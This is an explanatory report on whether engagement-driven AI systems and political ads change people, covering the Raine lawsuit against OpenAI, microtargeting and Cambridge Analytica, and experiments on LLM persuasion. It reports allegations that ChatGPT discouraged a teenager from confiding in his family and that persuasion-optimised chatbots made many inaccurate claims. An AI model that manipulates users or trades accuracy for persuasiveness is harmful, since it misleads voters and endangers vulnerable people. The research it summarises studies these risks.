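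The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and failed to stop conversations about suicide. They also allege that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to sources of help. Seven more suits followed the same month, some over deaths and others over mental breakdowns. As of early 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot had caused a user's death.

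The chat logs in these cases can show what a chatbot told someone and in what order, but it is much harder to establish what he would have done without it. Attachment matters to that question because a teenager who trusts a chatbot more than anyone else may be more easily influenced by it, and may also have stopped confiding in people who could have helped. The four-week trials can't confirm or exclude either possibility, because they studied adults who mostly weren't in crisis.

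## Political microtargeting in real campaigns

Feeds and chatbots can change what people think while trying to hold their attention. In political advertising, a campaign pays to influence people, and microtargeting lets it use their personal data to do so. Suppose a candidate for governor wants to win over 50,000 voters who may be worried about hospital closures. What each of them sees depends on three separate acts:

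- The campaign chooses the 50,000 people. This is targeting.
- It may write one version of the ad about maternity wards for young parents and another about ambulances for pensioners. This is tailoring.
- The platform's software decides which of the 50,000 actually see the ad, and how often. This is delivery.

Jacobs-Harukawa, in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, makes the same distinction between targeting and tailoring. A campaign can target without tailoring by sending the same ad to everyone on a carefully chosen list. Whether tailored messages persuade better than generic ones is a separate question, which researchers mostly study in survey experiments.

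### From a voter file to an ad

American campaigns start with public records of who is registered, where they live and which elections they voted in. The usual steps from there are:

1. The campaign surveys a few thousand of these voters about whom they support.
2. A statistical model learns which facts in the records go with which answers, then gives every voter a score, usually from 0 to 100. A Trump support score of 35 means roughly that the model expects 35 in 100 people with similar records to support him.
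3. The campaign selects a range of scores. In 2020 Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, chose voters with Trump support scores between 30 and 70 and turnout scores between 20 and 80.
4. It uploads the list to a platform, which matches the people on it to accounts. Facebook matched 60% of Acronym's list, according to Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.
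5. The campaign sets a budget, and the platform starts showing the ad to the people it matched.

The political scientist Eitan Hersh told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018) that party registration, race, gender, age and neighbourhood predict votes well, and that data on shopping and hobbies has added little. Boat owners lean Republican, for example. But if a campaign knows that a man is 55, white and living in a wealthy Republican seaside town, it already expects him to vote Republican, so learning that he owns a boat barely changes the prediction.

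Campaigns commonly treat voters with mid-range scores as persuadable, but Hersh found almost no relationship between this definition and who is undecided or torn. A voter with such a score may be a firm Democrat whose age and address look Republican. Campaigns also struggle to learn from their mistakes because the ballot is secret. A shop can see who bought its widgets after an ad and adjust its targeting, as the researcher David Rand points out in MIT News' *Study*, but a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted.

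Campaigns mostly use these tools on people who already agree with them. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) used Meta's internal data to see which ads people got in the six weeks before the 2020 US election. About 62% of the political ads shown to Facebook users in their control group were "list-targeted", meaning the advertiser had uploaded a list of people, targeted visitors to its website, or asked Facebook to find users similar to a group it already had. Democrats mainly saw Democratic presidential ads and Republicans mainly saw Republican ones, while undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Of the presidential ads, 46% asked for donations and only 26% were meant to persuade.

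The audiences were often broad, too. Men made up 40% to 60% of the audience for about three-quarters of political ads, though about 15% of ads went almost entirely to one sex.

### What the delivery system adds

A platform shows an ad to some people on the list more than others. It holds an auction for each space in a feed, and an ad's chance of winning depends on both the advertiser's bid and how likely the user is to respond. An ad that Democrats tend to click is therefore cheaper to show to Democrats, even if the campaign wanted to reach both parties.

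In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2021) bought political ads on Facebook and found that it cost more to reach people whose politics, as Facebook inferred them, didn't match the ad. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024) examined more than 80,000 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election. The people who saw the ads often differed from the audience the parties had specified, and populist parties got more views per euro than others.

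This makes it harder to say why American partisans saw mostly their own side's ads in 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the strategy was deliberate, given the heavy use of lists. That is probably right for fundraising, since few Republicans donate to Democrats, but the delivery system could also have produced some of the pattern.

### What Cambridge Analytica took and sold

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the British SCL group, worked on the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump and became notorious in 2018 for its use of Facebook data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, ruled against the company in 2019. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* sets out the facts behind the ruling.

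In early 2014 the company learned of research that predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they had "liked". It wanted to sell this kind of profiling to American campaigns, so it turned to Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University psychologist who already had a Facebook app. Kogan set up a new firm for the project, and Cambridge Analytica and SCL funded payments of a few dollars each to Americans who took a survey and let the app read their Facebook profiles. At the time, Facebook also let older apps collect data about users' friends. The app gathered the profiles of 250,000–270,000 survey takers and 50–65 million of their friends, who had never used it.

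Half of the participants at first refused to give the app access. The company and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information". But the app collected their Facebook user IDs, which identify people.

Kogan's software used the survey-takers' data to learn how likes related to five personality traits, then scored their friends on those traits from likes alone. His firm and SCL matched the scores to voter records. Kogan first delivered scores for people in 11 states, then in 2015 delivered a more limited set for the other 39.

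The FTC concluded that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users. The company was bankrupt by then and didn't contest the case, so the commission accepted the alleged facts without a trial. The final order forbids the company to mislead people about how it protects their data. In a related case, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their information.

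Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), spent three years on its own investigation and seized 31 servers and 42 computers. Its final letter to Parliament confirms the misuse of data, but describes a less impressive company than the one in the sales brochures:

- SCL claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. The largest consumer file it found evidence of had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people.
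- The company's methods were mostly standard ones, using free software that anyone could download.
- Some of its own staff doubted that the predictions were accurate and worried about what its leaders were saying in public.
- It had no part in Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, the party that had campaigned for the vote. Kogan's data on American voters could not have been used there.

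The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential election, but it couldn't determine whether any specific data had been used in any specific part of a campaign. At a later hearing in the UK Parliament, the MP Kevin Brennan suggested to the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, that material since published by the former employee Brittany Kaiser might undermine the ICO's conclusions.

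### Did it change any votes?

Neither regulator measured whether the company's ads had persuaded anyone, because their job was to decide whether it had broken the law. Hersh looked for evidence of persuasion from the company or anyone else and found none. Trump's victory isn't evidence that the ads worked, because many other things in 2016 could have affected the result, and Cruz's rise in Iowa isn't evidence either.

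The personality scores were probably inaccurate. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told Parliament that he had been right about all five traits for roughly 1% of people and wrong about all five for 6%. He said the scores were better than random guesses but worse than assuming everybody was average. An average guess can do better because most people are close to average on most traits. If someone's true anxiety score is 55 out of 100, a guess of 50 misses by 5, while a noisy model that predicts 80 misses by 25.

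Kogan had an interest in playing down what he had sold. But the ICO also thought the models would be much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data had been used to train them. It also found that staff had expressed doubts in internal messages, which were not written for Parliament.

Even accurate scores might not have helped much. The company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, described sending gun-rights messages to uncertain voters and tailoring them to each recipient's predicted personality. Hersh expected this to change few opinions, partly because in his own experiments voters punished candidates for ads clearly meant for someone else. The losses from such mistargeting often cancelled the gains from reaching the right people. He stressed that he was highly uncertain, because the public didn't know exactly what the company had done.

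The people whose profiles the company took had a legitimate grievance whether or not anyone changed their vote. To show that the ads worked, the company would have had to withhold them from a random group of voters and then compare that group with the voters who were shown the ads.

### A campaign with a control group

In 2020, Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Beforehand, it randomly set aside voters who would never receive its ads. Aggarwal and colleagues compared official turnout records for 1,711,547 people in the targeted group with those for 287,735 who had been set aside. The targeted people whom Facebook matched saw Acronym's ads an average of 754 times.

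The advertising had no measurable effect on overall turnout. The estimate was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.30 to a rise of 0.17. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the two groups is only just statistically significant, with an interval from 0 to 1.4.

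The gap warrants caution. The researchers had planned to compare registered Democrats and Republicans, but 72% of the sample had no recorded party. They switched to Trump support scores after seeing early voting data but before receiving the final turnout figures. The fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

But the comparison counts everyone in the targeted group, including the 40% whom Facebook didn't match. If none of them saw the ads, the gap among people who did would be about 1.2 points (0.7 ÷ 0.6). The experiment recorded only whether people voted, so it can't show whether anyone switched from Trump to Biden. It also left out voters over 55, because Acronym hadn't kept a complete list of whom it targeted.

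Ads that simply encourage people to register to vote don't seem to do better. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of social media campaigns aimed at under-registered groups, two of them run with advocacy groups. The campaigns reached many people but had no effect on registrations.

### Six weeks without political ads

Allcott and colleagues removed ads that people would otherwise have seen. Their experiments covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the six weeks before the 2020 election. They removed all political ads for some users and only the list-targeted ones for a separate Facebook group. The comparison with that separate group is one of the most direct tests of targeting with personal data. People in it saw about 10 political ads a week instead of 23, and 0.55 presidential ads instead of 4.7.

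Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The experiment was precise enough to rule out changes of more than 0.024 standard deviations in Trump's favourability and 0.69 percentage points in turnout. Both turnout effects in Acronym's campaign were smaller than that, so the two studies don't conflict.

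In one contrary result, people who lost only the list-targeted ads were slightly more likely to vote for Trump, which could mean that such ads had been helping Biden. Chance is the likelier explanation, because the result was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, and it came mainly from people who would have seen relatively few political ads anyway.

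Six weeks is a small part of an American campaign. As with switching off a ranked feed, removing ads in late September can't show whether earlier ads had already changed people's opinions. The Acronym experiment is better in this respect because its control group never received the ads.

The ads may still have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 30 net votes per $1,000 spent. An earlier estimate for television is about 6, so Facebook ads could have been several times more cost-effective than television ads without the experiment detecting it.

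### Studies that report larger effects

Some studies find that online ads changed votes. Liberini, Redoano and colleagues (2018), in *Politics in the Facebook Era*, used daily prices for Facebook ads in 2016 to estimate how hard campaigns competed for different kinds of voter, then compared these estimates with a national election survey. They concluded that targeted ads had persuaded undecided voters to support Trump and had encouraged Republicans to turn out.

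*The role of social media ads for election outcomes* (Bär, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared candidates in the 2021 German election who advertised different amounts. About 200,000 more ad views were associated with 2.1% more votes for a candidate.

Neither study assigned ads at random. Ad prices may rise for voters who are already moving towards a candidate. A German candidate with a bigger advertising budget may also have more volunteers, more press coverage and a better chance from the start. Bär and colleagues tested how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole relationship, and thought it unlikely that one did. The check is reasonable but can't replace a control group.

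The effects may be larger in some elections. American presidential candidates are so familiar that most people learn little from another ad, but voters probably know less about their mayor. Allcott and colleagues compare their own estimate, which is below 1 vote per 1,000 views, with earlier work that includes an experiment on Mexico's 2018 municipal elections. In that experiment, ads about the performance of the parties in office moved an estimated 23 votes per 1,000 views, though this figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 14.

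### From people reached to votes moved

Aggarwal and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many votes Acronym moved by changing who turned out:

1. About 448,000 people in the targeted group leaned towards Biden. A rise in turnout of 0.4 percentage points adds about 1,800 voters.
2. About 439,000 leaned towards Trump. A fall of 0.3 points removes about 1,300 voters.
3. If all the added voters chose Biden and all the missing ones would have chosen Trump, Biden's net gain was about 3,100 votes.
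4. Divided equally among five states, that is about 620 votes per state.

This is generous to Acronym. If the added and missing voters split about 65 to 35, as their scores would predict, the net gain was about 900 votes. Biden won Arizona, the closest of the five states, by 10,457 votes, so the effect on turnout didn't decide any of them. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and 620 votes would have been enough to change that result.

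The estimate leaves out people who would have voted anyway but changed sides. Each of them moves the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. The share of people reached who must switch to overturn a result is therefore:

share = margin ÷ (2 × people reached)

If Acronym targeted about 340,000 people in a state, 1.5% of them would have to switch candidates to overturn a margin of 10,457 votes, and 0.08% to overturn a margin of 537.

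No experiment so far could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.08%. Even an effect of 1.5%, or 3 net votes for every 100 people reached, is hard to rule out. Allcott and colleagues' interval for the effect of seeing all the Facebook ads, for example, runs from a loss of 0.2 net votes per 100 people to a gain of 4.2. A large experiment that finds no effect can therefore rule out a mass change of opinion, but it doesn't show that ads never decide an election.

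Ads can decide an election only if the race is close and one side gains more from its ads than the other. If both parties win 3 net votes per 100 people from equally large audiences, the margin doesn't change. Small budgets also can't do much. Aggarwal and colleagues think it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 changed turnout enough to affect the result, given how little $8.9 million in ads achieved in 2020.

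### Ads made with AI

Generative AI mainly makes tailoring ads cheaper. Acronym ran 536 different ads in 2020, and a language model could draft that many in an afternoon. A campaign would still have to pay for every view, find persuadable voters, and work out which ads had changed their minds.

The best-known figures from the 2024 elections concern how much AI material circulated. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases of political AI content in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Neither count measures persuasion, and Meta's figure wouldn't include an honest ad written by AI.

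A campaign could measure the effect on votes by extending Acronym's design. It would randomly assign voters to AI-made ads, conventional ads or no ads, then compare their turnout and survey them about their choice. To test whether AI chooses audiences better, the campaign would instead run the same ads in every district, using AI to pick the recipients in a random half and ordinary voter scores in the rest.

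## Whether tailoring a political message makes it more persuasive

A tailored message can persuade people even if the tailoring contributes nothing. If an ad written for pensioners moves them 5 points towards a candidate, an ad written for everyone might have done the same. To learn what tailoring adds, researchers have to compare the tailored messages with the best single message the campaign could have sent to everyone.

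Suppose the candidate for governor has three ads about hospitals, and half of her 50,000 voters are young parents and half are pensioners. The invented numbers below show how many points each ad adds to her support, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Ad | Young parents | Pensioners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternity wards | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Ambulances | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Waiting times | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tailored (maternity wards for parents, ambulances for pensioners) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

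The tailored ads add 5 points compared with no ad, and 4 compared with mismatched ads, where parents hear about ambulances and pensioners about maternity wards. They add about 1.7 points compared with giving each voter one of the three ads at random, and 1 compared with sending everyone the ad about waiting times. All four figures are accurate, but the candidate can use only the last to judge whether personal data is worth paying for.

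In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect if each person gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message

Microtargeting relies on different groups responding differently to the same message. If one message works best on everybody, a campaign gains nothing by tailoring it, however much it knows about its audience. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers dispute that groups respond differently, but reports that most scholars think microtargeting persuades people.

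The campaign also has to guess correctly which ad suits each voter. If the candidate sends the wrong ad to a quarter of her voters, the average effect falls to 4 points (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1), and she would have done as well without any data. Cambridge Analytica's inaccurate personality scores would probably have led to many wrong guesses.

### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from ads for cosmetics and phone apps. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues reported on three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted users who had liked pages popular with, for example, extroverts or introverts. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ads.

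Those percentages are increases on a very low base. The cosmetics campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, or roughly 12 per 100,000. A 50% advantage could mean 15 purchases per 100,000 instead of 10. The campaign also compared matched ads with mismatched ones, which makes tailoring look better than a comparison with a good generic ad would.

Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery software, rather than chance, had determined who in each audience saw an ad. The extroverts who saw the ad aimed at extroverts may therefore have been more likely to buy anyway than the extroverts who saw the other ad. Meta's current tool for comparing ads has the same problem. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, explain that the tool splits an audience into separate groups, but the delivery software still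 selects who sees the ad within each group.

Nobody knows whether this selection exaggerated or understated the benefit of matching. Either way, cosmetics purchases are weak evidence of what changes people's minds about political issues such as immigration.

### Testing which ad works on whom

Ben Tappin and colleagues came much closer to the right comparison in 2023, using ads about American policy. They showed ads to survey participants and measured how much each one changed opinions. They then used a machine-learning model to estimate which ads worked best on which kinds of people. New participants saw the ad estimated to work best on people like them, the ad that had done best overall, or a random ad.

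In the first of two studies, the tailored choice outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies, and using more than one personal characteristic to choose the ad did not detectably increase it. In the second study, the model also chose which policy the ad covered, and tailoring had a smaller advantage.

This is the best evidence that tailoring can work, and it suggests that a campaign doesn't need thousands of facts about each voter. But a 70% improvement adds little when the original effect is small. If the best single ad moves opinion by 2 points, tailoring adds another 1.4 points.

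### Messages written for one person

A language model can also write a new message for each voter. In 2024, Almog Simchon and two colleagues found that people rated political ads as slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their own openness to new experiences. But people may call an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't show that the ads changed anyone's mind.

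When researchers measured opinions instead, the advantage disappeared. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) built a website that inserted people's demographic and political details into instructions for GPT-4, which wrote a message for them on the spot. Among 8,587 participants, the tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226), and changing the number or type of personal details had no clear effect.

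Generic messages from language models are already fairly persuasive, so tailored ones have to outperform a strong baseline. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants in which such generic messages shifted opinions, even on divisive proposals such as a ban on assault weapons.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring. In May 2024 they had GPT-4 argue against people's own views on immigration (1,862 Americans) or on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). They randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of four approaches:

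- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's personal and political characteristics
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 encouraged people to find their own reasons to change their minds

The first three approaches did about equally well, with most shifts between 2.5 and 4 points, although the researchers had expected each approach to work better than the one before. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no clear effect. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, but not smaller ones. Argyle and colleagues caution that some harder-to-obtain fact about a person might be more useful than the ones they gave GPT-4.

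### A field test on Meta's platforms

Survey participants have to look at the message in front of them, so El Fraihi and colleagues tested AI-written ads on Facebook and other Meta platforms. The ads promoted a Guardian travel article, not a political message, to four British audiences: women, men, people aged 18–24 and people over 55. Each audience got five versions of the ad: one with only a picture, one with a generic text, and three with personalised texts. These adapted the tone, introduced themes thought to suit the audience, or emphasised the parts of the article most likely to appeal to it.

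None of the three kinds of personalisation reliably increased likes, comments and other responses. Among women, 27% responded to the ad with an adapted tone and 21% to the generic text, but 26% responded to the picture alone. Fewer over-55s responded to the ad with a tone adapted for them (14%) than to the generic one (19%). In a separate survey of 800 people, men, women and young adults each chose the generic ad as the most appealing.

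The wording did affect who saw the ads, which supports the objection to the 2017 campaigns. When the researchers specified no audience, 63% of the people who saw the picture-only ad were men. The figure fell to 54% when the ad had text in a tone that suited women. Ads whose tone or themes were adapted for over-55s reached fewer of them, about 8% of the audience instead of 14%.

The field test has the same weakness as those campaigns, so it can't isolate the effect of the wording on any one person. It also measured responses to ads for a travel article, and each version reached only about 480 to 820 people. Still, it suggests that advertisers can't count on simple demographic tailoring to improve an ad's results.

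### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Those by Matz and Simchon measured clicks, purchases and ratings, all of which can rise without a change in political opinion.

How a message is tailored also matters. Tappin and colleagues used data to learn which ads had worked on whom, whereas GPT-4 had to predict from a profile what would appeal to a 60-year-old Conservative. Such predictions are often plausible but wrong, as the ads for over-55s show.

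The true gain from tailoring may be too small for most of these experiments to detect. Hackenburg and Margetts's published figures are consistent with anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8, by a rough calculation. A true gain of half a point would be consistent with both their study and Argyle and colleagues' experiments. Detecting a gain that small requires tens of thousands of participants.

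### Personal data in conversations with chatbots

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments that produced 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants stated their opinion on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change it, and stated their opinion again.

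The researchers used personal data in three ways. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations paired with the same kinds of data, plus age, gender, party and other details. In the third method, a second model used the data to pick the most promising of several draft replies.

On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, so tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. Other changes mattered more:

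| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

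Picking among draft replies helped the companies' own models much less, by about 0.6 points. But it raised the effect of a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and personal data would add the least to its persuasiveness.

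The 0.43 points measure what a chatbot gains from having information about a person before the conversation starts, not the value of adapting to that person, because a chatbot without this information can still respond to what the person writes. If a man says he opposes a new railway because of the cost, any competent model will talk about cost.

This may be one reason conversations persuaded people more than fixed messages did. A conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. But a conversation also contains more arguments and takes more time, so we can't credit the whole difference to adaptation. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because they used an older model and kept the conversations short.

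*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports a more impressive result for personal data. Among 900 participants, the odds of greater agreement with an opponent after a debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 and was given the participant's age, politics and a few other details than when the opponent was human. That figure includes any advantage GPT-4 had over humans without the data, which was smaller and could have been due to chance. Personal data may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show by how much.

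### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, and the instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points.

A language model checked more than 466,000 of the claims made in the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate overall. Its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy was lower when the models were pushed hardest to persuade. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, which shifted opinions by 15.9 points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

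The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for them is that a model asked for 25 facts instead of 10 runs out of accurate ones and adds false ones.

An honest persuader may therefore lose little by sticking to the truth, but audiences don't penalize one who is careless with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments, which found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

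### AI against expert persuaders

These later experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and tested whether skilled people could be as persuasive as a chatbot. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a person or an AI model, without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy questions and were paid for about eight hours of preparation.

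| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

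The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This doesn't prove that the number of claims made the difference, because the restriction also made the AI slower and its arguments less developed.

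In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because persuaders chose their own approach, but it fits the finding that it is hard to make a good general argument more persuasive by tailoring it to the listener.

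### How long the effects last

Most of the shift wears off. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues retained 36–42% of it. A follow-up survey in September 2026 covered 2,782 participants from the contest with expert persuaders, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

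If a campaign talked to voters in January, little of the persuasive effect would remain by November, but a conversation in the last week of October could still matter on election day. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, or they might bore people. Nobody has yet tested repeated conversations over a whole campaign.

### Voters in real elections

Opinions on a railway or a tax may be easier to change than opinions on a presidential candidate. About two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions of the candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, as Vargiu and Nai describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

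A chatbot promoting Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. It also reports that the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The points measure how strongly someone supports a candidate, not how many people changed sides, so a Trump voter whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

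The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. Opposition voters there shifted more, by around 10 points. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, PsyPost reports. According to Scimex, the chatbots persuaded people more with factual claims about policy than by discussing the candidates' personalities, but some of those claims were wrong, and the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false claims.

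These chatbots tailored their arguments to what each participant had said about politics. The headline figures compare support before and after a tailored conversation, so they can't show whether the chatbots would have been less persuasive using the same arguments for everyone.

### From opinions to actions

Nearly all of this research measures opinions, but campaigns also want people to vote, give money and volunteer. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

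How much a version of the AI changed opinions was not significantly correlated with how many petition signatures it got (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

This limits what a campaign can learn from the experiments on tailoring. Personal data that adds 0.43 points to a shift in opinion might have a larger effect on turnout, or none. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers urgently need to repeat the comparison between personalised and generic messages with behaviour as the outcome.

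The AI also raised more money in the contest with expert persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than a control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 7p more. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

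### Would voters stay for the conversation?

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid for it, whereas a voter who gets a text from a campaign's chatbot can ignore it. The conversations with expert persuaders and with AI lasted a median of 14 minutes, and unpaid voters may be unwilling to discuss housing policy with a stranger for that long.

Some evidence suggests that people don't stay in these conversations only for the money. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes. Still, they had already chosen to spend part of their day on surveys and had no feed to scroll through while they waited for a reply.

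Low participation would shrink a chatbot's average effect. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points when they have a proper conversation with it, but only 1 in 200 of the voters it contacts does so. The average shift across all contacted voters is then 0.05 points. A video ad that moves viewers by 0.1 points would have twice the average effect if all those voters saw it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, included the cost of getting people's attention in their simulations. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48–$74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those prices, $1 million would persuade about 13,500 to 20,800 people instead of 10,000. That would be a useful but modest saving, and the researchers doubt that a campaign could currently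 get enough people to talk to a chatbot for large-scale use.

The voters who did reply would also differ from survey participants. Many would already support the candidate, so a chatbot might be more useful for getting them to act than for converting opponents. In the petition experiments, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Opponents would have good reason to distrust a chatbot sent by the other side, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was biased. But distrust may not protect people completely. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still shifted their views.

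General-purpose chatbots don't have the same problem getting attention, because people start the conversations themselves. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, sometimes about politics. A company that made its chatbot favour one side wouldn't have to pay for an audience or buy a voter file. But the large experiments so far have mostly tested chatbots instructed to persuade, so they don't show how much an ordinary conversation about the news changes anyone's vote.

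## What the three cases have in common

Feeds, AI companions and political ads may all change people through the same process. That claim needs five premises:

1. The system acts on a measured response, such as watch time or a thumbs-up, that stands in for what the person values.
2. It adjusts its output to raise that response.
3. The person comes back to it, or it keeps reaching the person.
4. The person changes.
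5. The changed person responds differently, and those responses shape the next output.

The last premise makes the process a loop. A commuter may pass the same billboard every day and come to want what it advertises, but the billboard doesn't change in response to her. A loop could keep strengthening a want it helped create.

| Premise | Feeds | AI companions | Political ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on a stand-in response | Shown | Shown for some chatbots | Shown for clicks, missing for persuasion |
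| Adjusts to raise it | Shown | Shown for some chatbots | Shown for clicks, missing for persuasion |
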